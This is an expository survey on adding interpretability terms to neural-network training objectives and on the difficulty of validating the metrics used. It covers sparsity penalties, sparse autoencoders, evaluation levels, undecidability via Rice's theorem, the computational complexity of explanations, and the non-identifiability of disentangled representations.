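# Interpretability as a training objective, and the problem of checking its metric

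## What it means to train a model to be interpretable

Interpretability research tries to make the workings of machine learning models understandable to people. This is needed because nobody writes down the procedure that a neural network follows. Developers choose an architecture, data and a training process. Training then sets the network's parameters, which may number in the billions, and someone has to work out afterwards what they compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) counts a network's decision-making as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

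Most interpretability research starts after a developer has trained a model for performance. An older approach is to design models to be interpretable from the start. Small decision trees, short lists of rules and linear models with few terms are readable because their designers limited their size before fitting them to data. It is an open question whether designers can do something similar for a large neural network by including a measure of interpretability in the training objective, and how anyone would check that measure.

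### The loss and the interpretability term

A training loss is a single number that measures how badly a model does on its training data. For a model that predicts the next word of a text, the loss is high when the model gives the actual next word a low probability. Each training step computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly (the gradient), then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training therefore doesn't directly favor a property that leaves the loss unchanged.

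One way to ask for interpretability is therefore to add it to the loss, as a weighted sum:

minimise L(θ) + λ · P(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L(θ) for the task loss, and P(θ) for a penalty that falls as the model scores better on some interpretability metric. Such a metric is a number used as a proxy for how well a reader can understand a model or an explanation of it. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts, and the product λ · P(θ) is the interpretability term. Adding a penalty to the loss is an old method. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) gives average loss plus a complexity term as the template for a very large number of learning algorithms. In its version for decision trees, the penalty is a constant times the number of leaves.

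The other standard way is a constraint:

minimise L(θ) subject to P(θ) < C

Rudin and Carlson illustrate training for interpretability with medical scoring systems. The algorithm searches for the most accurate linear model with only a few nonzero coefficients, all whole numbers between −10 and 10. One resulting model scores the risk of seizures in intensive-care patients using six items, each worth one or two points, which a doctor can add up at the bedside.

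Suppose P counts a network's active connections, those whose weight is not zero. Each active connection then adds λ to the sum that training minimizes. If λ is 0.001, keeping a connection that lowers the average task loss by 0.003 makes the sum smaller, while keeping one that lowers it by only 0.0004 makes the sum larger. In a real network the connections interact, so how much one lowers the loss depends on which others remain, but the same comparison applies. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. A very large λ removes every connection, which leaves a network that is very easy to understand but useless, because it produces the same output for every input.

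An average gain of 0.0004 may be a tiny improvement on every input or an improvement of 0.4 on one input in a thousand. The formula treats the two alike, so a network can become simpler by dropping its handling of rare cases, which may be the ones an inspector most wanted to see.

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) applies this penalty to neural networks and explains why nobody can minimise it directly. The penalty is a count, which jumps from one whole number to the next and so has no useful gradient. Searching every pattern of on and off connections is also impossible, since 1,000 connections allow 2^1000 patterns. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth approximation of the count, which is itself a proxy for how easy the network is to understand.

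Training a model to be interpretable can give researchers a smaller object to study. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares transformers (the network design behind current language models) that have most of their weights set to zero with dense ones of comparable pretraining loss. The circuits, the parts of the network sufficient for a given simple task, were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models. A small circuit can still be hard to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights are interpretable, and a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models pass, which is not true of dense models.

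For convex problems, whose loss surface is a single bowl, the weighted sum and the constraint are interchangeable, given the right λ. Neural networks are not convex, so this equivalence can fail. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand: minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε at 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where the objective is about 0.87. Minimising cos x + c · sin x instead never gives this answer, whatever the value of c. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint is violated. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, which easily satisfies the constraint but gives the objective its worst value.

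In practice, C also specifies the result directly, whereas λ specifies only how much of one objective to trade for another. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, the goal was a network with half its connections active. Two starting guesses for λ gave 25% and 85%, and it took five more full training runs to come within a percentage point of the target. A constrained method can reach the target in one run by adjusting λ during training, raising it while the model violates the requirement and lowering it once the model meets the requirement with room to spare. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) likewise sets a target density for each group of weights instead of a penalty coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues add that constraints help with accountability, because raising C visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering λ relaxes it but passes for routine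 tuning. They do not recommend constraints everywhere, since a weighted sum may suit a soft preference better, and a model that meets a constraint on its training data can still violate it on new data.

How much training a model to be interpretable reduces its task performance is an empirical question. Rudin and Carlson say that there is very often an interpretable model about as accurate as the best black box (a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret), and that the main difficulty is finding it.

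### Reading a network: activations, probes, SAEs and automated scores

Counting connections ignores what the network does with them. Most richer metrics start from activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next while the network processes an input. Unlike parameters, activations change from one input to another. Interpreting activations one neuron at a time works poorly, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can store more features than it has neurons if it represents each feature as a direction (a pattern across many neurons) and uses only a few directions at once.

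A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They label a set of inputs, such as true and false statements, record the resulting activations, and fit the classifier to predict the labels. A linear probe picks out one direction for the property. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a successful probe detects a correlation, so the model may not use the information even though it is present in the activations. A probe also finds only properties that researchers thought to label.

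Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second, small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its own loss commonly has the weighted form again:

minimise ‖a − â‖² + λ · S(z)

where a is the original activation, â the reconstruction, z the list of how strongly each dictionary direction is active, and S a measure that grows as more of them are active. The reconstruction loses something. When researchers ran GPT-4 on the output of an SAE with 16 million directions, Sharkey and colleagues report, its language-modelling loss became that of a model with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

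An SAE doesn't label the directions it finds. To label them at scale, researchers show a language model the passages on which a unit (a neuron or a dictionary direction) is most active and have it write a description, such as "names of rivers". A language model then uses only the description to predict when the unit will be active on other passages. The automated interpretability score is the accuracy of those predictions. This method is fast and needs no people, but it relies on descriptions drawn from strongly activating passages, which can suggest a plausible description even for a randomly chosen direction.

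Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. Training a model to be interpretable can produce explanations that sound plausible but are not faithful.

### Three targets of optimisation

"Optimising for interpretability" can mean changing an explanation, changing the system that produces explanations, or changing the model.

In the simplest case, the model stays fixed and someone searches for the best explanation of it. Rudin and Carlson give an example from criminal justice, in which ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The journalists found that race had a significant coefficient and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin and Carlson object that COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way, and that the evidence for dependence on race disappears once an analyst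 allows for this. Whoever is right, a good fit to the outputs was not enough to establish what the score computes.

An explainer is a method or second model that produces explanations of the model under study. Training an SAE optimises an explainer, as does training a language model to write better descriptions of neurons. The model under study still does not change, but the explainer uses the same parameters for every explanation, so any bias it learns in training will recur in all of them.

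Finally, training with an interpretability term changes the model itself. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, follow Rudin in drawing the line here between interpretable machine learning, which designs models that people can follow, and explainable machine learning, which provides after-the-fact explanations of models that people can't follow. In symbols, training with an interpretability term searches over the model's parameters θ, rather than over explanations e or the explainer's parameters φ.

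The difference between optimising an explanation and optimising the model matters most when the metric is wrong. Over-optimising an explanation or an explainer on a bad metric produces a bad explanation, but the model is unchanged and others can still examine it with a better method. Over-optimising the model on that metric can change its computation until it scores well, and what researchers learned about the metric from ordinary models may then no longer hold.

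### Who judges, and how often

The paper that most later work cites on evaluation is by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They distinguish three levels:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts real users in front of the real task. If a model is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose with its help, and the experimenter counts whether they do better. Explanations written by other humans make a good baseline.
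- **Human-grounded evaluation** keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that lay subjects can take part. Subjects may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change in the input for the output to change.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. Some formal property, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights, serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the one that is wanted.

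Doshi-Velez and Kim say the first two levels require time, money and ethics approvals, which is already a burden for a single study. Training multiplies that burden because the interpretability term must be recalculated at every step, after the parameters have changed. If a run has 100,000 steps and one person takes a minute to judge each, the judging takes about 69 days without a break. The judgements would also provide no gradient for updating the parameters. A designer can collect human judgements occasionally and fit a model to predict them, but each training step then uses the model's predictions, which are again a proxy that doesn't involve people.

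So only evaluation at the functional level is practical inside a training loop, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once human experiments have validated the class of models or the penalty.

### A formula for part of understanding

An interpretability term needs a metric precise enough to optimise, but any such metric captures only part of what it is to understand a model, and there is no agreed formula for the whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim found little consensus on what interpretability is. Rudin and Carlson see no reason to expect a single measure of it, since prediction has many, such as accuracy and false positive rate, and different fields use different ones.

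Interpretability metrics have a more basic problem than slow standardisation. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people want interpretability when the objective is incomplete. On their account, people ask to see the reasoning because nobody can list every way a complex system might fail, or fully express a notion like fairness in code. If they are right, adding an interpretability term is an attempt to repair an incomplete objective with another formula, which may be incomplete too.

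The most ambitious attempt at a general formula is *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), which defines interpretability relative to a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time. It derives three penalties. The first applies when the model's concepts don't rise and fall with the user's, for example when the user judges one apple rounder than another and the model doesn't. The second applies when the output changes although none of the shared concepts does. The third applies when the output depends on the concepts in a way the user can't reason about. If the user can handle only straight-line relations, the third penalty is the size of the output's second derivative with respect to a concept c, which is zero for a straight line and 2 for c². Each penalty is weighted in the loss by its own λ, which training adjusts.

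Barbiero and colleagues claim that models built this way match opaque ones in performance, and that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. They also concede that penalties in the loss only encourage the wanted properties locally, and that a designer has to build these properties into the architecture to guarantee them. The formulas are exact, but their value depends on how well the premises describe the user. For example, a sum of a thousand concepts also has a second derivative of zero, but no human can hold it in mind, so the theory needs a further limit on the number of concepts. Different premises about the user give a different, equally consistent theory. Whether a model is interpretable may also be undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. The search for its correct interpretation may be ill-posed, meaning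 that it has no solution, has more than one, or has one that changes sharply with small changes in the data.

A partial metric can be useful until someone optimises it, at which point it tends to stop tracking what it stood for (Goodhart's law). Sharkey and colleagues discuss an example in SAEs called feature absorption, where the metric is sparsity. Suppose one dictionary direction stands for "begins with e" and another for "elephant". Both should be active on the word "elephant", but activating only the second is sparser, so training pushes the first towards "begins with e, except elephant". This improves the sparsity measure but makes the first direction harder to describe correctly.

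The natural remedy is a held-out metric, which designers keep out of training and use only to check the result. Designers also need a reason to trust that metric. Doshi-Velez and Kim would use human experiments to provide one, but a simplified experiment also produces a number, such as the share of outputs that subjects predicted correctly, and the link between that number and success at the real task must be tested too. In this regress of metrics, each check is another metric that needs its own check. Whether the regress has a natural end is disputed.

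### When more brings nothing

Designers also need to know when to stop optimising or adding metrics. Saturation is the point after which doing more of either brings no further improvement, and it matters which quantity is meant to improve.

Many interpretability metrics have a best possible value by construction, so the interpretability term can reach a limit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) follows four such metrics as training compute grows. Two are losses that cannot fall below 0, and the other two are scores that cannot exceed 1 and 5, respectively. A straight-line extrapolation would run past these bounds, so the paper fits curves that level off. Near the limit, the term can reward almost no further improvement, however interpretable the model actually is.

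People's understanding of a model may stop improving long before the interpretability term reaches its maximum, or long after. Only a study with people can detect this. If they predict the model's outputs equally well with 50 active connections per task and with 20, removing the last 30 improved the metric without helping anyone understand the model.

Further metrics may not change which model ranks higher. If ten independent held-out metrics already favor one model, an eleventh that agrees adds too little to be worth computing. But if all ten reward sparsity in some form, their agreement is weak evidence, and a different kind of metric could still reverse the ranking.

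## Theory: can a procedure decide whether a model is interpretable?

A designer who trains models to be interpretable would like a test that correctly determines, for any model, whether people can understand it. Such a test may be impossible in principle. Rice's theorem, from computability theory (the study of what procedures can and cannot work out), is a general result about tests on programs.

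The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input and the inputs on which it runs forever. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, the property is undecidable, which means that no procedure can accept an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has the property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose someone had a checker for the property "answers yes to every input". Given any program P, they could write a new program that runs P, discards the result and then answers yes. The new program answers yes to every input if P stops, and never answers if P runs forever. Running the checker on the new program would therefore show whether P stops, which no procedure can do for every P.

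### Reverse engineering as a formal problem

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) applies Rice's theorem to the task of understanding a network. Gurushankar and Grover write about the brain, but their definition of reverse engineering covers any network of simple computing units. They start from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's view that understanding a system means being able to fix it. They don't count simulating a system as understanding it, because a simulation reproduces what the system computes without showing how.

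In their model, a system is a finite graph of nodes, each of which stores a symbol. At every time step a node replaces its symbol with a function of that symbol, the symbols of the nodes that feed into it and at most one symbol of the input. An intervention changes the function at one node at one time step. Someone also specifies sets of desirable behaviours, for example all those in which an addictive stimulus brings no reward. An agent has reverse engineered the system if it can produce a program that meets these conditions:

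- The program takes at most M bits to write down.
- Given any of the specified sets, it outputs a smallest set of interventions that brings the system's behaviour into that set, or "no solution" if this would take more than L interventions.
- It may run at most Q experiments, each of which reveals whether some proposed interventions produce a behaviour in a specified set.

The limit M rules out an agent that stores the effect of every possible intervention in a giant lookup table.

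Gurushankar and Grover prove that no agent can do this for every system, even one that has the system's complete source code. Their theorem assumes that the nodes can store infinitely many different symbols, such as all fractions, and that each node's function is computable. At least one specified set must contain some behaviours and exclude others. M is unlimited, L can be any number, and Q is zero. With infinitely many symbols a single node can hold any amount of information, and such networks can carry out any computation that a computer can. The proof then takes five steps:

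1. Suppose an agent could reverse engineer every such system.
2. Take any program and build a network that computes the same thing.
3. Give the network to the agent, and ask the program it produces for the smallest set of interventions that brings the behaviour into a set F, where F contains some behaviours and excludes others.
4. If the answer is "no interventions", the behaviour is already in F. Any other answer means that it is not.
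5. The agent would thus decide, for every program, whether its behaviour is in F, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

The proof uses only the case of zero interventions. The agent can't recognise that a system already behaves as desired, which is a question about inputs and outputs. The proof doesn't depend on the difficulty of finding the right parts to change, or on requiring a short program, since M is unlimited. It does require Q to be zero, because a single experiment with a change that alters nothing would answer the question. The theorem therefore establishes less about mechanisms than the definition might suggest. Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no procedure can tell, for every such network, whether a given node ever takes a nonzero value on any input.

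They can reverse engineer three toy systems. The first is a square grid of N × N nodes in which a message travels along the diagonal. The program can make the message come out at another node by listing the nodes on a shortest path from that node to the diagonal, and the number of bits it needs grows only with the logarithm of N. The second is a "butterfly" network that delivers two bits to both of its outputs, although each link carries one bit at a time, by sending a combination of the two over the middle link. Changing the top link affects one output, changing the bottom link affects the other, and changing the middle link affects both. The third is the network for the fast Fourier transform, a standard signal-processing algorithm. If one change can alter exactly the chosen outputs, the program finds where to make it by stepping back a known number of layers from any of those outputs,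 then confirms the result with one experiment.

Engineers designed all three, with regular wiring and a known function at every node. Gurushankar and Grover contrast them with the brain's reward network, where neuroscientists know a good deal about which regions influence which but not what the regions compute. In a made-up example, one group of neurons excites two later regions and another group inhibits them. If both regions receive the difference of the two signals, one intervention achieves the goal. If one region receives the ratio instead, it can take two interventions, even though a diagram of excitation and inhibition would look the same in both cases.

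Their definition only partly fits artificial networks. They require the fewest possible interventions because each one in a brain may mean surgery, and they say they see no natural reason for this requirement in machine learning, where editing many weights takes little more effort than editing one.

### What a network computes and how it computes it

*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024) proves a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. A property is extensional if it depends only on the function the network computes, and intensional if it depends on the algorithm. Robustness to small changes in the input is extensional, while running time is intensional. By this theorem, no procedure can decide for every recurrent network whether it has a given extensional property, unless all networks have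 the property or none do.

Their model of a recurrent network has an unlimited number of registers, each of which can hold an arbitrarily large whole number. Besides the usual matrix multiplications, it has instructions for counting up, counting down and jumping. These instructions alone can run any program, and the proof uses them to show that the model is as powerful as a general computer. The theorem therefore holds for general computers that can also do neural network arithmetic, and it has little to do with trained networks.

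Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) applied Rice's theorem more broadly, concluding that no general procedure can tell whether an intelligent machine is safely contained. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that this follows only if containment depends solely on the machine's outputs. He calls a trait semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem applies only to semantic traits. "Has exactly ten internal states" is a syntactic trait, and anyone can decide it by counting the states.

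Fox proves that any nontrivial trait that sets a limit on running time is syntactic, since a programmer can always slow a program down without changing its outputs. He conjectures that intelligence is such a trait, because people would hesitate to call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to answer each query. If he is right, Rice's theorem alone doesn't settle whether intelligence is decidable.

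Fox argues only that nobody has proved these traits undecidable, which doesn't show that anyone can decide them. He also proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable, such as any that consists of a nontrivial semantic trait plus a few extra machines. Running time gives another example. For any program P, we can write a new program that, on an input of length n, simulates P for n steps and then runs for an enormous amount of time if P has stopped by then. The new program is fast on every input exactly when P never stops. A general test of whether programs stay within a time limit (one generous enough to allow the simulation) would therefore solve the halting problem too.

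On most accounts interpretability is also syntactic. Two networks can compute the same function, one in a few readable steps and the other through thousands of tangled connections, and a reader may understand only the first. Whether a procedure can decide interpretability then depends on the definition. A procedure can decide whether a network has fewer than 1,000 nonzero weights by counting them. Whether the network has a one-page description that gives the right output for every input depends only on the function it computes, even though this sounds like a question of readability. By Rice's theorem, that property is undecidable for programs in general.

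Brcic and Yampolskiy's (2021) survey, *Impossibility Results in AI*, lists Rice's theorem as proven but "unexplainability" as unproven, because the argument for unexplainability treats an explanation as if it were a proof.

### Finite networks and certificates

A trained network stores its weights and activations with limited precision and accepts inputs of limited length, so it has finitely many possible inputs, and a checker can in principle try them all. Gurushankar and Grover acknowledge that if the nodes of their systems can store only finitely many symbols, the systems are equivalent to machines with a fixed number of states, and the reverse engineering problem becomes decidable.

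A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million input combinations, which a computer can go through quickly. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10^4699 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. For networks of practical size, the obstacle to checking every input is therefore the amount of computation required.

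Rice's theorem also allows proofs about particular models. Fox points out that it rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but that someone may still prove that a particular program has the property. Dantsin and Wolpert likewise note that engineers verify software even though no procedure works for all programs.

Training doesn't have to judge arbitrary models either. It can search only among models that carry a certificate, meaning evidence that a simple checker can verify:

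minimise L(θ) subject to θ ∈ C

where C is the set of models with a valid certificate. Suppose a bank wants a credit score that never falls when an applicant's income rises. If no weight in the network is negative and no activation function ever decreases, a higher income can't lower the score, and the checker only has to read the weights. Some networks with negative weights also behave as the bank wants, but the checker rejects them because it can't tell. So the designer gives up some acceptable models, perhaps including the most accurate one, in exchange for a test that is never wrong about the models it accepts. Compact proofs of a network's accuracy are another kind of certificate. In each case the certificate covers only the property it is about, and a network whose score rises with income may be hard to understand in every other respect.

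### Which explanations are expensive to find

Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to answer a question grows with the question's size. A question counts as tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For NP-complete questions, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a tractable method that always finds one, and most researchers believe that none exists.

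*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to explain their decisions. It considers four questions about a model with yes-or-no features, which a small linear classifier can illustrate. The classifier accepts an applicant when 3a + 2b + 2c is at least 4, where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. An applicant with all three features scores 7.

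At least two features must change to reverse the decision, because losing any one of them leaves a score of at least 4. Features a and b are sufficient for acceptance whatever c is, since they add up to 5. No single feature is sufficient, because even a alone gives only 3. If a is fixed at 1 while b and c vary, the model accepts three of the four possible applicants.

With three features, anyone can answer these questions by hand. The table gives the worst-case computational complexity as models grow. The results in the decision tree column also hold for a somewhat more general class of diagrams that Barceló and colleagues study.

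| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes reverse the decision? | tractable | tractable | NP-complete |
| Does a given set of features suffice? | tractable | tractable | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | tractable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many completions of a partial input does the model accept? | tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

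A "no" answer to a coNP-complete question is easy to check. Here, "no" means that some setting of the remaining features changes the decision, which anyone can confirm by running the network on that setting. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete question combines both kinds of search, since it asks for a set of features that preserves the decision under every setting of the others. #P-complete questions ask how many solutions exist, which is at least as hard as determining whether one exists.

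For a linear classifier, checking whether a set of features suffices is easy, because the worst case is found by setting each remaining feature to the value that counts most against the prediction. In a multilayer network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so there is generally no such shortcut.

Multilayer networks are never easier to explain than linear classifiers or decision trees, which matches the common opinion that they are harder to interpret. Which of the other two is easier to explain depends on the question. Small sufficient sets are easy to find for linear classifiers and hard to find for trees, while the opposite holds for counting.

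These four questions concern the relation between a network's inputs and its decisions. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, ask similar questions about a network's inner parts. They study the search for circuits in multilayer networks, such as a small set of neurons that reproduces the full network's output on its own. Many versions of this search are intractable, including finding the smallest such circuit for a single input, and several remain intractable even when an approximate answer is allowed. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10^41 different subsets of 20 neurons, and the results imply that, under standard assumptions, every method needs an enormous amount of computation for some networks.

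More modest questions are tractable. One is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. If neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, the circuit works at the start and fails by the end, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. Binary search finds such a point in about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. The circuit left just before that removal contains at least one neuron it needs, but the others may be unnecessary.

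These are all worst-case results. Trained networks may be much easier than the worst case, and training could favour networks for which the questions take little compute to answer. But the results still affect how far one can trust a metric such as circuit size. Researchers normally report the smallest circuit their search found, and a smaller one may exist. An interpretability term that rewarded small circuits would therefore also reward networks whose circuits suit the search method. Finding a small circuit also doesn't show that it is the only one.

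### How large an explanation has to be

Even a short explanation can be hard to find. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) studies the length of explanations, using Kolmogorov complexity, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function. Let K(f) be this number for a model f, and let ε(k) be the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve. ε(k) never increases as k grows. Rao proves that if error means the largest disagreement between the explanation and f on any input, ε(k) reaches zero only when k reaches K(f).

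This follows almost directly from the definitions. An explanation that agrees with the model on every input computes the same function f, so its program can't be shorter than the shortest program for f. That bound depends on the function, not on the size of the network, so a very large network may have a very short perfect explanation. For example, a network with a billion weights might only compute whether the number of ones in its input is even, which a one-line program can also do. A designer can't use K(f) as an interpretability metric, because no procedure computes it in general. Any program that reproduces the model gives an upper limit on K(f), but a shorter one may exist.

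An explanation can be shorter if it is allowed some error. Rao considers functions of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose output changes by at most L for each unit of distance. To describe such a function to within an error δ, one can divide the space of inputs into small cubes and state one value for each. Cutting each side into L√d/(2δ) pieces, rounded up, is enough. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two inputs take 64 cubes and ten inputs take 16^10, about a trillion.

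Rao's calculation gives a description length that is always sufficient, but it doesn't show that a given function needs that length. It therefore doesn't establish Rao's conclusion that models with many inputs are especially hard to explain. For example, a function that returns 5 for every input satisfies the same condition in any number of dimensions, and its description is "always 5". This function is also a counterexample to Rao's claim that a matching lower limit holds for every function of this kind.

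*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact classification for one form of explanation. It starts with a classifier c that sorts inputs into two groups, and a class H of simple yes-or-no questions, such as "is the point to the left of this line?". An explanation is a decision tree built from questions in H. Its size is its depth, the largest number of questions it uses on any input. Its error is the probability that it disagrees with c on an input drawn from some data distribution.

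They use three definitions. The classifier is approximable by H if, for every distribution and every error above zero, some finite tree achieves that error. It is interpretable by H if, in addition, the same function of the error limits the tree's depth for every distribution, once the error falls below a threshold that may depend on the distribution. It is uniformly interpretable if that limit holds for all distributions and all errors.

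The theorem assumes that H has finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest number of points that questions from H can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane meet this condition. For every such H and every c, exactly one of the following holds:

1. c is not approximable by H.
2. c is approximable by H but not interpretable by H.
3. c is uniformly interpretable by H at constant depth: some number κ, which depends only on c and H, limits the depth needed for every distribution and every error.

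The theorem rules out intermediate cases, in which the depth would grow slowly for some classifiers and quickly for others as the permitted error shrinks. If the VC dimension of H is infinite, the constant bound on depth is replaced by one that grows with the logarithm of 1/error. Bressan and colleagues leave open whether the depth has to grow at all in that case.

Suppose a classifier labels points in the plane by whether they are inside a disc. If the tree may use only vertical lines, it can't separate two points that lie one above the other, so the disc is not approximable. If the tree may use lines in any direction, it can approximate the disc as closely as we like. But the data can concentrate ever more tightly around the edge, and the tree then needs ever more lines, so the disc is approximable but not interpretable.

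Now suppose that no data fall in a thin ring just outside the disc. A polygon whose edge lies within the ring separates the two groups perfectly. If the ring's width is a tenth of the disc's radius, eight sides are enough, and a tree of depth eight can check them one by one. If the width is a hundredth of the radius, the polygon needs 23 sides. The classifier is now uniformly interpretable, with the same questions available to the explainer as before, because no input comes arbitrarily close to the boundary between the two groups.

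The proof has two cases. In the first, trees of some fixed depth d can do slightly better than random guessing on every distribution. A fixed number of these trees, voting together, then classify nearly all the data correctly. Stacking them produces one large tree that counts the votes, and its depth doesn't depend on the permitted error. In the second case, no fixed depth is enough, so for each depth there is a distribution on which trees of that depth can't reliably beat random guessing. On a suitable mixture of these distributions, the required depth exceeds any proposed limit.

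A tree of constant depth may still be too large for a person to read. The theorem sets no upper limit on κ, and a tree of depth 20 can have a million endpoints. Bressan and colleagues also don't address how hard it is to find the tree. The middle case can't arise for a classifier with finitely many possible inputs, because if trees can approximate it at all, some finite tree reproduces it exactly, and that tree's depth serves as κ. So for trained networks, the size of κ matters more than whether it exists.

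When a classifier is uniformly interpretable, the depth of the tree needed to explain it stops growing as the required accuracy rises. This result concerns the size of an explanation and doesn't determine how many metrics are worth computing. Bressan and colleagues fix one measure of error and one of size at the start. Another metric, such as how often readers predict the classifier's output from the tree, could still reveal something that neither measure captures.

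The size of an explanation can level off by one measure and keep growing by another. In an example from Bressan and colleagues, the classifier picks out the number 0 from all the whole numbers, and the only permitted questions have the form "is the number between 1 and n?". Zero comes up half the time, and larger numbers are increasingly rare. One question is enough for any level of accuracy, so the depth of the tree stays at 1. But no single value of n works for every level: an error of one in a million requires n = 19, and one in a trillion requires n = 39. As n grows, it takes more digits to write down, and Rao's measure would count those digits, so it would keep growing while the depth stayed the same.

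## Theory: does a network have one correct interpretation?

Even if undecidability and limited computing power were no obstacle, a search for the correct interpretation of a network could still fail, because there may be no correct interpretation or more than one. In the early twentieth century, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, there is only one, and it changes only slightly when the data change slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

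Simple arithmetic problems can fail each of these conditions. "Find a real number whose square is −1" has no solution, and "find two numbers that add up to 10" has infinitely many. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2 have exactly one solution, x = 2 and y = 0. But if the second total is 2.001, the solution becomes x = 1 and y = 1, so a measurement error of 0.001 changes both x and y by 1.

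In interpretability, the data are the network and its activations on a set of inputs. A solution is a faithful explanation of the network that a person can follow.

### Whether a readable explanation exists

Every network has at least one perfectly faithful description, its own list of weights. The only reason to doubt that a correct interpretation exists is that it must also be readable. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes the sceptical position that faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, until they are useless to people. He replies that biologists aren't discouraged from trying to understand living things, and that neural networks should be a good deal easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built.

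Full access to a system makes experiments easy and exact, but it doesn't guarantee that a short, faithful explanation exists. A network that has memorised a million random phone numbers is deterministic and open to inspection, yet no complete explanation of its answers is much shorter than the list of numbers.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat the existence of an interpretation as a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, meaning when they do well on data they haven't seen. They are hopeful because a network generalises by picking up regularities in the world, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. They accept that a network may memorise some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, which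 the conjecture doesn't cover.

### Learning separate factors from images

Researchers working on image models ran into the uniqueness problem when they tried to train for a kind of interpretability called disentanglement. They wanted a network to describe each image by separate factors, such as an object's position, size and colour. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in the representation. The network had to find these factors from unlabelled images. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

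Two factors are enough to see why. Suppose a program draws rectangles from two independent numbers, z₁ for width and z₂ for height, each taken from the same bell curve. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These two numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A rewritten program could start from u₁ and u₂ and produce the same images with the same frequencies. But changing the width alone changes both u₁ and u₂, so a representation that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other, and the program that made the images can't be identified from the images alone. The bell curve makes the example simple because it looks the same from every direction, but the theorem guarantees infinitely many such rewritings for independent factors with any smooth-enough distribution, including uniform ones.

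Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. Each method added its own interpretability term to the training loss, a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They repeated every setting with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. When they picked the best setting by one metric on one data set, it did at least as well as a random setting in 80.7% of trials with a new seed. This fell to 54.9% when both the metric and the data set changed.

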